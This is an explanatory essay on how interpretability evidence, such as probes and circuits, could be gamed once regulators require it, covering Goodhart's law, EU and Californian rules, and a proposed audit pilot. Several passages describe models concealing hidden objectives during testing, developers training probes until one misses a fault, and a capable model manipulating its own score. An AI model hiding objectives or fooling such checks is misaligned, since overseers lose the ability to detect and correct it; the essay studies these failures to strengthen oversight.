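# How interpretability evidence could be gamed once regulators require it

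## Interpretability evidence and Goodhart's law

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how models produce their outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts a modern model's internal numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its abilities by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

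Interpretability evidence is any finding about a model's internal workings, or any explanation of its outputs, that someone offers to support a claim about the model. Researchers produce it mostly to test ideas or find faults. A regulator could also demand it as part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people producing the evidence would then have a stake in the result, and they might learn to produce evidence that meets the requirement but is not true of the model.

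Suppose a regulator will license a large language model only if its developer shows that the model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that shapes the model's behaviour and that the developer neither intended nor can see in ordinary testing. The developer submits the result of a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output). To build the probe, engineers made many copies of the model, deliberately trained a hidden objective into half of them, and recorded the activations of all the copies on the same prompts. On copies held out from the probe's training, it separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The probe flags nothing when the developer runs it on the model it wants to sell, across 50,000 prompts.

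This filing could be worthless even if every number in it is correct. The probe may be detecting a side effect of the way the engineers planted the objectives, such as a change of tone, which an objective that arose by accident would not produce. The 50,000 prompts may include none on which a hidden objective would make a difference. The engineers may have trained eleven probes, found that three raised alarms, and filed one of the other eight. Or they may have used an early version of the probe during training and corrected the model whenever the probe raised an alarm, which might have removed the alarm but left the objective in place. The filing would look the same to the regulator in all of these cases. The 0.99 was measured on the doctored copies, so the regulator can apply it to the product only by assuming that the product resembles them.

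### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. It is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation of a model's decision can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns £31,000, and the lender's software gives low income as the reason. The applicant, the clerk and the regulator all accept this, since lenders do refuse people with low incomes. But if the income is raised to £60,000 and the address stays the same, the model still refuses. If the income stays at £31,000 and the postcode is changed to one across the river, the model approves. The postcode caused the refusal, so the explanation is unfaithful. A casual check of past decisions might not reveal this, because poorer postcodes contain more people with low incomes,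 so low income and refusal go together in the records. An applicant who then worked for a pay rise would still be refused, and a regulator looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would examine the wrong input.

The lender's explanation is post-hoc, meaning that software computes it after the fact for a model that nobody built to be understood. Some researchers avoid the problem by building models that people can read directly. Sharkey and colleagues give small decision trees and linear models as examples. A reader can follow the steps these models compute, so an explanation is less able to differ from the actual computation.

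A faithful explanation can also fail to convince. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. They also describe a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, where a person would simply carry. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. An official who judged explanations by whether they sounded sensible might well have rejected both. Models often solve problems in ways that people would not, and in those cases requiring convincing explanations makes true ones more likely to be rejected.

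To tell the two apart, someone has to intervene, as with the changed postcode, or test the explanation on data other than those that suggested it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper calling for common standards in the field, discusses "interpretability illusions", claims that look correct but fail elementary checks. One check is to run the method on a model with random weights, or on data with scrambled labels. If this produces an equally persuasive explanation, the explanation does not depend on what the model learned.

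### What the main methods produce

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to one of a trained model's decisions. The best-known methods are SHAP, which adds the inputs in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the trained model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. Users take the inputs with the largest contributions to be the reasons for the decision, so a faithful attribution in the lending example would rank the postcode first.

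Researchers train a probe on a model's activations for examples already labelled for some property, such as whether a statement is true. The result is a classifier with a score, often an AUROC, and researchers take a high score to show that the model represents the property internally. Lan and colleagues list confusing correlation with causation as the characteristic mistake here. A probe can pick up information that is present in the activations but does not affect what the model does.

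Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. They then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and treat an active feature as a sign that the model is handling that concept. An inactive feature is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because a feature can fail to activate on some cases of the concept it is labeled with, an effect called absorption. An inactive "deception" feature would therefore be poor proof that no deception is taking place.

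Activation patching tests causes. Researchers take two prompts, a clean one and an altered one, run the model on the altered prompt, and replace one part of its internal state with the same part from the clean run. If the clean behaviour returns, they conclude that the part contributes to it. With F as some measure of the behaviour, the score for a component k is:

Δ(k) = F(altered prompt, with k's activation from the clean run) − F(altered prompt)

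For instance, suppose the model has to name the city of the Eiffel Tower on the clean prompt and the city of the Colosseum on the altered one, and F is its raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". If F is −4 on the altered prompt and +1 after the replacement, Δ(k) is 5, and component k appears to carry much of the information that leads the model to "Paris". Lan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the experimenter's choices. A poorly chosen altered prompt can produce false effects by pushing the model into internal states it never reaches in normal use, and switching from raw scores to probabilities can change the ranking of the components.

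A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To find one, they choose a behaviour and a set of test prompts, score many components by patching, and keep a small connected group. High scores alone do not show that the model does the task this way. Lan and colleagues also require minimality: for every component k in the circuit C, removing k should make the circuit match the full model M less well. If F_D measures the mismatch on a dataset D, the condition is F_D(M, C without k) > F_D(M, C).

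Researchers can follow these methods honestly and still reach different answers. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. A regulator who received only one of the first two would have had a credible, peer-reviewed account and no sign that it was incomplete.

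### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about money, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people gain by raising it. From the late 1960s Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, studied whether the quantity of money in the economy could guide policy. His early results suggested that money had quite a stable relationship to output and prices, according to Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018) in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*. The relationships broke down after governments began to base policy on such quantities.

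In *goodharts law* (2018), on a central banking blog, Goodhart recalls that he expected some decline after the oil shock and the property crash of the early 1970s. He was struck that the breakdowns were worst for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. He repeats a line attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." McIntyre (2000), a web page about the law, cites an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrain one kind of money, business can move to another kind that they do not count.

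At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line. Later writers usually attribute the law to "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", one of two papers by him that the Reserve Bank lists among its conference volumes. The exact wording is less certain. Goodhart names his 1984 book as the best place to find the sentence, but Hartmann and colleagues quote a version from page 96 of that book in which the regularity "will collapse", without "tend to".

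*What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the idea with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales reliably predict births a year or so later, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and births continue as before. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that the policy disturbed. Nobody in this example cheats, and the same can be true at an AI developer. If engineers adjust a model until a probe no longer flags a problem, the probe may stop working even though everyone involved believes they are fixing the model.

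Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that he arguably has scholarly precedence over Goodhart. Campbell held that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. A developer who had trained a model against the regulator's own probe could make the same defence.

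The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who adapted it from Hoskin more than twenty years after Goodhart stated the law. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern applied it to the auditing of British universities in a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, in March 1997. In the published version, Strathern (1997) wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (p. 308, according to the entry *Goodhart’s Law* in FORRT's glossary for teaching open research).

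The difference in wording matters for regulation because later versions made a stronger claim. Goodhart's first version included "tend to", which Hoskin and Strathern dropped. Steele suspects that even Goodhart overstated the point for effect. Campbell treated the problem as a matter of degree and allowed that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune. On his reading, interpretability evidence need not become useless once regulators require it. How much it degrades would depend on the stakes attached to it and how easily a developer can influence it. Later writers have tried to model this relationship formally.

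### The worry in three parts

Goodhart's law raises a first worry for interpretability, which is that plausible explanations will replace faithful ones. When a probe score or a circuit is used for research, a good result is some evidence that researchers have understood something about the model. That evidence is already imperfect. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picked examples among the field's existing faults, and they cite work arguing that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. If a licence depended on the result, a developer with several candidate explanations would have a commercial reason to submit the one officials would accept, and officials usually cannot check which is true.

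A mandate could also freeze the set of interpretability methods in use. Regulators need filings that they can compare, so they would be inclined to name acceptable methods. Firms would buy software and train staff for those methods, auditors would write checklists around them, and replacing a method would become expensive even after researchers had shown that it misleads. Lan and colleagues favour standards because without them nobody outside the field can tell sound studies from unsound ones, and they point to medicine and biology as fields where common guidelines have helped. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to stay open to revision so that the field does not lock in its assumptions too early. It is harder to say whether guidelines could stay open to revision once licences depended on them.

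Lastly, a legal requirement could draw effort away from research, because the people able to prepare a competent filing would largely be the people able to improve the methods. That loss would matter because the methods are unfinished. Sharkey and colleagues judge that the field has considerable distance to cover on most of its goals, and that its methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement. On the other hand, a requirement might bring in money and staff that the field would otherwise never get. Whether research gained overall would depend on how much of the new money went to research rather than paperwork.

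These problems would make each other worse. A fixed list of methods is easier for developers to game, and with fewer independent researchers, a false explanation would be more likely to go unnoticed.

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, all of this is a forecast, and the example of the developer with the probe is hypothetical. Lan and colleagues report that interpretability findings still go largely unused in safety-critical work because nobody can certify them, so there is no series of mandatory filings that would show whether such evidence becomes less reliable over time. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers raise an explanation's score without improving the explanation, and from industries such as consumer lending, where the law has long required firms to give reasons for their decisions.

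## What rules and proposals ask developers to show

Most current rules leave developers to choose how they explain or test their models. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) classified 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks by the evidence each accepts. By their count, 14 accept behavioural evidence, meaning observations of a model's outputs, sometimes with supporting documents. They classed only one, a Californian bill called SB-1047 that the governor vetoed in 2024, as needing full access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and to its training data. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, so the count is rough.

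### What European law requires firms to explain

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "correctly interpret" the output.

Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 sets no threshold for the fidelity of an explanation and names no method of checking it, although the word "correctly" seems to call for a faithful one. The article also doesn't specify what an overseer has to interpret. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.4, and the clerk knows that this means an estimated 40% chance of repayment. She has interpreted the output correctly in one sense, even if she doesn't know that the applicant's postcode produced the score.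 Seth and Sankarapu argue that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that appear to have influenced the output most, would technically satisfy Article 14. Such a map is weak evidence of what the model computed, because large models represent many overlapping concepts in the same neurons.

This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators gave late technical standards as one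 reason for changing the law. Standards tell providers in detail how they can comply, so the people drafting them may end up deciding what "correctly interpret" means in practice.

Under Article 86 of the Act, someone affected by a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system has the right to ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and it must also have an adverse impact. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, and a company could argue that the right does not cover any systems before then.

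"Clear and meaningful" describes how the explanation should seem to the person who receives it. An applicant can judge whether an explanation is clear, but she cannot tell whether it is true without access to the model, as in the earlier lending example.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. She relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a firm might instead tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the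 result. A firm that believes the information includes trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

This test covers faithfulness as well as clarity, because "actually applied" refers to what happened inside the firm. The Court's suggestion resembles the changed-postcode check in the lending example. An authority with access to the model could rerun the changed cases and check whether the firm had reported them correctly. But the firm chooses which changes to report, so it could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of £200,000 would have led to approval without mentioning the postcode.

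General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. If such a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art tools and deliberately try to make it misbehave. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice finished in July 2025. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the evidence that the Code accepts is behavioural. If they are right, a provider can comply without any account of the model's internals.

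### California's disclosure law

California's SB-53, passed in 2025 after SB-1047 was vetoed, covers developers of frontier models. As Seth and Sankarapu describe it, a developer must publish a report on how it assessed catastrophic risks and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. SB-1047 would also have required a third-party safety determination and a way to shut the model down. SB-53 requires no audit before launch. It rewards a clear and complete report, but nobody outside the company has to look inside the model to check whether the report is right.

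### Fragile assurance and the incentive gradient

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs think these rules depend on claims that behavioural tests cannot support. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but they think regulators and developers treat it as better supported than it is.

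The argument depends on the difference between showing that a model has a property and showing that it lacks it. A developer can prove that a model can write a working computer virus by getting it to write one. Behavioural tests cannot prove that the model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. Running more of these tests does not help. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of abilities.

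One paper defines an "audit gap" using five levels of access to a model, from lowest to highest: behavioural (someone can only query the model), outside-the-box (they also see documents), grey-box (they see some internals, such as activations), white-box (they have the full weights and training data) and state-embedded (government officials check with legal powers). A law or framework has a gap when the evidence it accepts assumes a higher level of access than independent evaluators routinely have. In all seven cases the paper examines most closely, evaluators lack enough access for at least one claim.

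Their treatment of SB-53 shows that part of this gap comes from how they read the law. SB-53 accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence, which should make A_i low. They still give the law their worst rating because they believe a meaningful report would require developers to rule out hidden objectives and loss of control. But this requirement is their inference about what the law presumes. As they describe the explicit duty, a developer could meet it with an honest report admitting that it could not rule these things out. Few of the rules they list expressly demand proof about a model's internals, so the title of their paper overstates the position. Their point about behavioural tests still holds for any regulator who does demand such proof.

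Seth and Sankarapu use an "incentive gradient" to explain why weak evidence persists. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own AI industries to compete, and easy tests are more practical than hard ones. Nobody coordinates these pressures, but all of them favour evidence about outputs, which is quick to gather, over slow work on mechanisms. Once regulators accept the weaker evidence, later laws are likely to copy the standard. Seth and Sankarapu present this as a reason to expect the gap to last and do not claim to have proved the cause.

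The same pressures would apply to interpretability evidence if regulators required it. A probe is quick to run and produces a single number, whereas working out a circuit can take months, and researchers may still disagree about the result. Companies in a hurry and officials with many filings to read would both prefer the probe.

### The pilot protocol

Seth and Sankarapu propose a six-part pilot that would add evidence about models' internals to the access developers already give outside evaluators before release.

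| Part | What happens |
|---|---|
| P1. Claim | The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, in a form that the verifier can test on its own examples. |
| P2. Three lines of evidence | The developer supplies a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. |
| P3. Floors | The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The developer and verifier may agree on stricter ones but not on lower ones. |
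| P4. Reproduction | The verifier reruns the developer's code in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed. |
| P5. Computing budget | The parties fix the amount of computing beforehand, for example one day on a single high-end chip. |
| P6. Publication | The verifier publishes a report whether the evidence reproduced fully, partly or not at all. |

One proposal uses the example of a claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer first reports how often the model refuses, as it would now. It then trains a probe to predict from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal. Next, it identifies a circuit of components whose removal makes the refusal rate fall below a threshold. Finally, it shows that the probe's signal or the circuit emerged during safety training and was absent from the earlier model.

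Because the computing budget is fixed, a developer cannot keep running computations until a result looks good, and a verifier cannot search indefinitely for a failure. The floors are set outside the contract to keep a friendly verifier from agreeing to floors that are easy to meet.

The first of P3's three floors is a probe AUROC of at least 0.95 on scenarios in which a model is concealing something and which the developer did not use to build the probe. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the probe scores a random example with the target behavior above a random example without it 95% of the time. Seth and Sankarapu took the figure from an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The floor is just below the lowest result in that one research setting. The experiment also tested for deception,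 whereas the example claim concerns refusals.

The pilot also requires that ablating (removing) a component change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between batches of requests. A component would meet the requirement if removing it lowered the refusal rate by 3 points, to 95%. The model would still refuse nearly everything without it, so the component could hardly be the main cause of the refusals. P2 separately requires the rate to fall below a threshold, but Seth and Sankarapu do not give its value. They also do not specify which runs the standard deviation covers, and a developer whose batches vary more would have to show a larger effect.

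The last floor is a "strictly positive" change between the model before and after safety training, so any increase passes, however small. It is the easiest of the three floors to reach, and it would rule out only signals that were already at full strength before safety training.

A more basic problem is that P1 accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of examples. Seth and Sankarapu want evidence about internals because behavioural tests cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, yet the example they give, refusing dangerous requests, is one that behavioural tests already address fairly well. To check a claim about hidden objectives, the verifier would need examples whose true answer it knew, and the obvious source would be models with deliberately planted objectives. The score would then have the same weakness as the 0.99 in the hypothetical filing, which came from doctored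 copies.

### Why they want it to be voluntary

Seth and Sankarapu do not want regulators to require any of this yet. They accept that interpretability is too immature to close the audit gap by itself, and cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. They think probes and some activation patching could run in secure environments today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models above about 405 billion parameters is still prohibitively expensive in those environments. Comparing a model before and after training also requires the developer to share the earlier version, which raises commercial concerns.

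They also reply to the objection that the pilot would replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile mechanistic evidence. They admit that a developer could train a model to have an easily probed representation, or a neat circuit, that played no role in safety once the model was in use. They answer that three kinds of evidence are harder to game than one, but this depends on how independent the three are. If the pilot fails to make such evidence reproducible, they want governments to demand less ambitious claims rather than accept a weaker substitute.

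Their long-term aim is less cautious than the pilot. They suggest that by 2028, a filing under Article 55, the part of the AI Act on general-purpose models with systemic risk, could include a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit. It would list the probe's AUROC, the size of the ablation effect and a code identifying the secure environment. They compare the certificate's handling to the standards banks follow to show they hold enough capital. The certificate could stay legally optional but become expected in practice if officials began to ask why some developers had not filed one.

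Seth and Sankarapu had earlier been more enthusiastic about certification. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) proposed that private auditors, certification bodies, insurers and buyers use interpretability as evidence. Certifiers would run standard tests to confirm that a circuit behaved the same way in each version of a model, and insurers would set prices partly by how robust the safety-critical circuits were. The paper also suggested that legal mandates could help align companies' incentives with safety. It warned that "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny, could undermine audits and create false confidence. Private certification would not remove that danger, because a developer whose insurance premium depended on a circuit's score would have much the same reason to raise it as one whose licence depended on it.

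### Disclosure and what laboratories already report

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, hoped for something like a medical scan for AI that would reliably find tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought it made no sense to require such scans "at least at this stage", because it was not clear what a law should ask companies to do. He proposed instead that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

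A duty to disclose has no minimum score, so a developer that found nothing useful could say so and still comply. This makes it harder to game than a licence test. But disclosure is partly meant to let people compare companies, which gives companies a reason to report selectively. Amodei writes that Anthropic is doubling down on interpretability and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it, so he has an interest in a public comparison that would probably favour his company.

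Anthropic already publishes interpretability results voluntarily. Amodei reports that its researchers used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He adds that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, so the researchers may have found 3% or less of them. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

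Seth and Sankarapu cite the same exercise as a success for interpretability, because the teams with those tools did much better than a team that had no access to the data. But that team lacked both the tools and the data, so access to the data may account for much of the difference. To measure how much interpretability adds, a regulator would need to compare teams with identical access, only some of which had the tools.

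Amodei gives one explicit target, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He forecast that the full scan would take longer, five to ten years. He puts no number on "reliably" or "most", and nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Anthropic could measure its progress on models with planted faults, where it knows the total, though planted faults may not resemble real ones.

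Outside evaluators report even less about models' internals. Seth and Sankarapu describe the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluated more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025, and of the non-governmental groups METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. All four test models mainly by their behaviour, under voluntary agreements with developers. Their reports do not usually include reproducible probes or circuits that bear on a particular legal claim. Seth and Sankarapu say the laboratories' own safety frameworks also rely on behavioural tests and internal review.

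Governments could also reward interpretability when they buy AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes uses and count the risks of an opaque system as part of its cost. To do that, agencies would need a way to rank developers' interpretability efforts. The fellow concedes that this is currently difficult and that standard metrics may be premature, and doubts that disclosure alone would make a ranking possible.

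### Which requirements could become pass marks

The floors in the pilot are the closest to a pass mark because they are already numerical minimums, which a regulator could easily copy into a licence condition. Seth and Sankarapu chose them for voluntary trials whose failures would be published, and under those conditions a developer loses little by scoring 0.93. If the same number decided whether a product could be sold, the developer would have strong reasons to try other probes or test scenarios until one reached 0.95. How hard it tried would depend on how much control it had over the probe and the scenarios, and in the pilot the developer builds the probe.

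Article 14 contains no numerical requirement, but a technical standard could add one. If a standard accepted one attribution method as proof that overseers can interpret outputs, providers would have a practical reason to use that method even where another was more faithful. The duty on general-purpose models could also change without amendment, because providers must use tools that reflect the state of the art, and officials might one day decide that this includes probes.

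Unlike a threshold, the ranking proposed for federal purchasing would reward a developer for each improvement in its position, so developers would have reason to keep raising their scores after reaching an acceptable level. A count of identified features would be easy to adopt but a poor measure, because a developer can increase it by training a larger sparse autoencoder, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

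The ruling in C-203/22 is the hardest to turn into a passing score. The Court asked for an explanation of a single decision about one person, which an authority with access to the model can check. For frontier models there is usually no comparable check, because nobody can test the effect of changing a hidden objective without knowing whether the model has one.

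## When a required measure stops tracking understanding

If a regulator made a probe score or a circuit a condition for a licence, that evidence could stop tracking understanding in several ways, and a fix for one might not fix another. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures into four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their notation, G is the regulator's true goal and M is the measure it uses because it cannot observe G. For interpretability evidence, G could be the faithfulness of an explanation and M the score in the filing.

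### The four variants

Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure M equals the goal G plus some error. Anyone who picks the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for an error that raises the score. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate explanations of one behaviour on the same prompts and submits the one with the best score. Part of that explanation's lead will come from prompts that happened to suit it. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this.

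Extremal Goodhart arises when a measure tracks its goal in the range people have observed but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in very strong winds, so that a given reading no longer predicts the same damage. Suppose researchers usually find circuits of 20 to 200 components, and the smaller ones tend to be more faithful because researchers can check them more thoroughly. If a regulator rewards small circuits, developers may file three-component circuits that leave out most of the mechanism.

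In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems optimised against imperfect scores, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so longer answers may be better on average, but choosing answers for their length does not make them more informative. Similarly, developers with large research teams might label many features in their models and also understand those models well. If a regulator noticed this and ordered every developer to label 10,000 features, developers could generate the labels with software without understanding their models any better.

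In adversarial Goodhart, an agent's goals differ from the regulator's. In the form that Manheim and Garrabrant relate to Campbell's law, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and favours cases where the measure's error is useful to it. A developer whose model has no serious fault can file the first probe it trains, but a developer that suspects a hidden objective, and would lose a product launch if the regulator found it, has a reason to keep training probes until one misses it. The errors then become concentrated in filings for models with hidden objectives, where they do the most harm.

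Another form of this problem is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Here the reward creates the unwanted behaviour. If a regulator gave developers credit for each fault they found with interpretability tools, some might leave easy faults in early versions to find later.

A capable model could also manipulate its own score. The 2022 scaling study says its experiments were not expected to capture this because its models were too weak to do it, but that it is entirely plausible later models could.

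### The best of 100 explanations

A small calculation shows how much the regressional variant can exaggerate. Let the score of an explanation be

S = F + N

where F is its faithfulness and N is noise from the test. Assume that F and N are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An explanation with F = 0 is average, and one with F = 1 is better than about 84% of explanations.

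The developer scores 100 explanations and files the best. The variances of F and N add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. F and N contribute equally to the variation in S, so on average half of any score comes from faithfulness. The filed explanation therefore has an average faithfulness of about 1.77.

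This explanation is still better than about 96% of those the developer could have produced. But its score is twice its faithfulness, and the most faithful of the 100 explanations would have an average faithfulness of 2.51. The developer cannot identify that explanation from the scores.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" In this example, applying Bayes' rule means halving every score. The regulator would not need to know how many explanations the developer had tried, because halving is right for each explanation whatever the number, but it would need to know how noisy the test is. With a noisier test, where N has a standard deviation of 2, the best score rises to about 5.61 while the average faithfulness of the explanation that earned it falls to about 1.12. The regulator could estimate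 the noise by scoring the filed explanation again on new prompts. If the choice of prompts caused all the noise, the average score in the original example would fall from 3.55 to 1.77.

The halving rule also depends on the noise being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

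To see why extreme errors matter, suppose that one explanation in 200 scores 10 because of a testing mistake, such as leaked test prompts, and that these explanations are of average faithfulness. If the developer tries 40 explanations and picks the highest-scoring one, its faithfulness averages about 1.25. With 100 explanations, the average falls to about 1.07, because there is a 39% chance that at least one has the mistake. With 1,000, it is about 0.02, so the search does no better than picking at random. This is the weak case. In the strong case, the mistake is more common among unfaithful explanations, and a long search picks a worse explanation, on average, than a random choice would.

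### Real analysis and presentation

Besides choosing among explanations it already has, the developer decides how to spend its researchers' time, and economists have a standard model of that decision. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes an employer (the "principal") who pays a worker (the "agent") for a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well.

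The worker chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task, at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy measurements, whose expected values are μ(t), and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measurement. The worker therefore chooses t to maximise αμ(t) − C(t). Knowing this, the employer sets the rates to maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where B(t) is the benefit of the work to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the measurement errors. The last term is the cost of making a worker's income depend on luck.

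Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, so paying more for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder one task is to measure, therefore, the less an employer should reward the tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the job accurately.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would teach the basic skills that appear in tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

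Suppose an interpretability team has 10 units of effort. Each unit it spends on analysis adds 1 to its understanding of the model and 1 to the score in its filing. Each unit it spends on presentation, such as choosing flattering examples or writing smoother labels, adds 2 to the score and nothing to understanding. Doing only analysis gives the team a score of 10 and an understanding of 10, while doing only presentation gives it a score of 20 and an understanding of 0. A team rewarded for its score will spend everything on presentation.

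If an auditor strikes out the credit for presentation with probability q, a unit of presentation is worth 2(1 − q) points on average, against 1 point for analysis. The team switches to analysis only if 2(1 − q) < 1, so q must be greater than one half. If the auditor catches presentation 40% of the time, a unit is still worth 1.2 points and the team does no analysis. If the auditor also deducted 2 points as a penalty for each unit it caught, analysis would be worth more whenever q was above one quarter.

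The switch is sudden because every unit of effort in the example has the same return. A real team would probably do some of both, since people usually learn more from the first hours of analysis than from the last.

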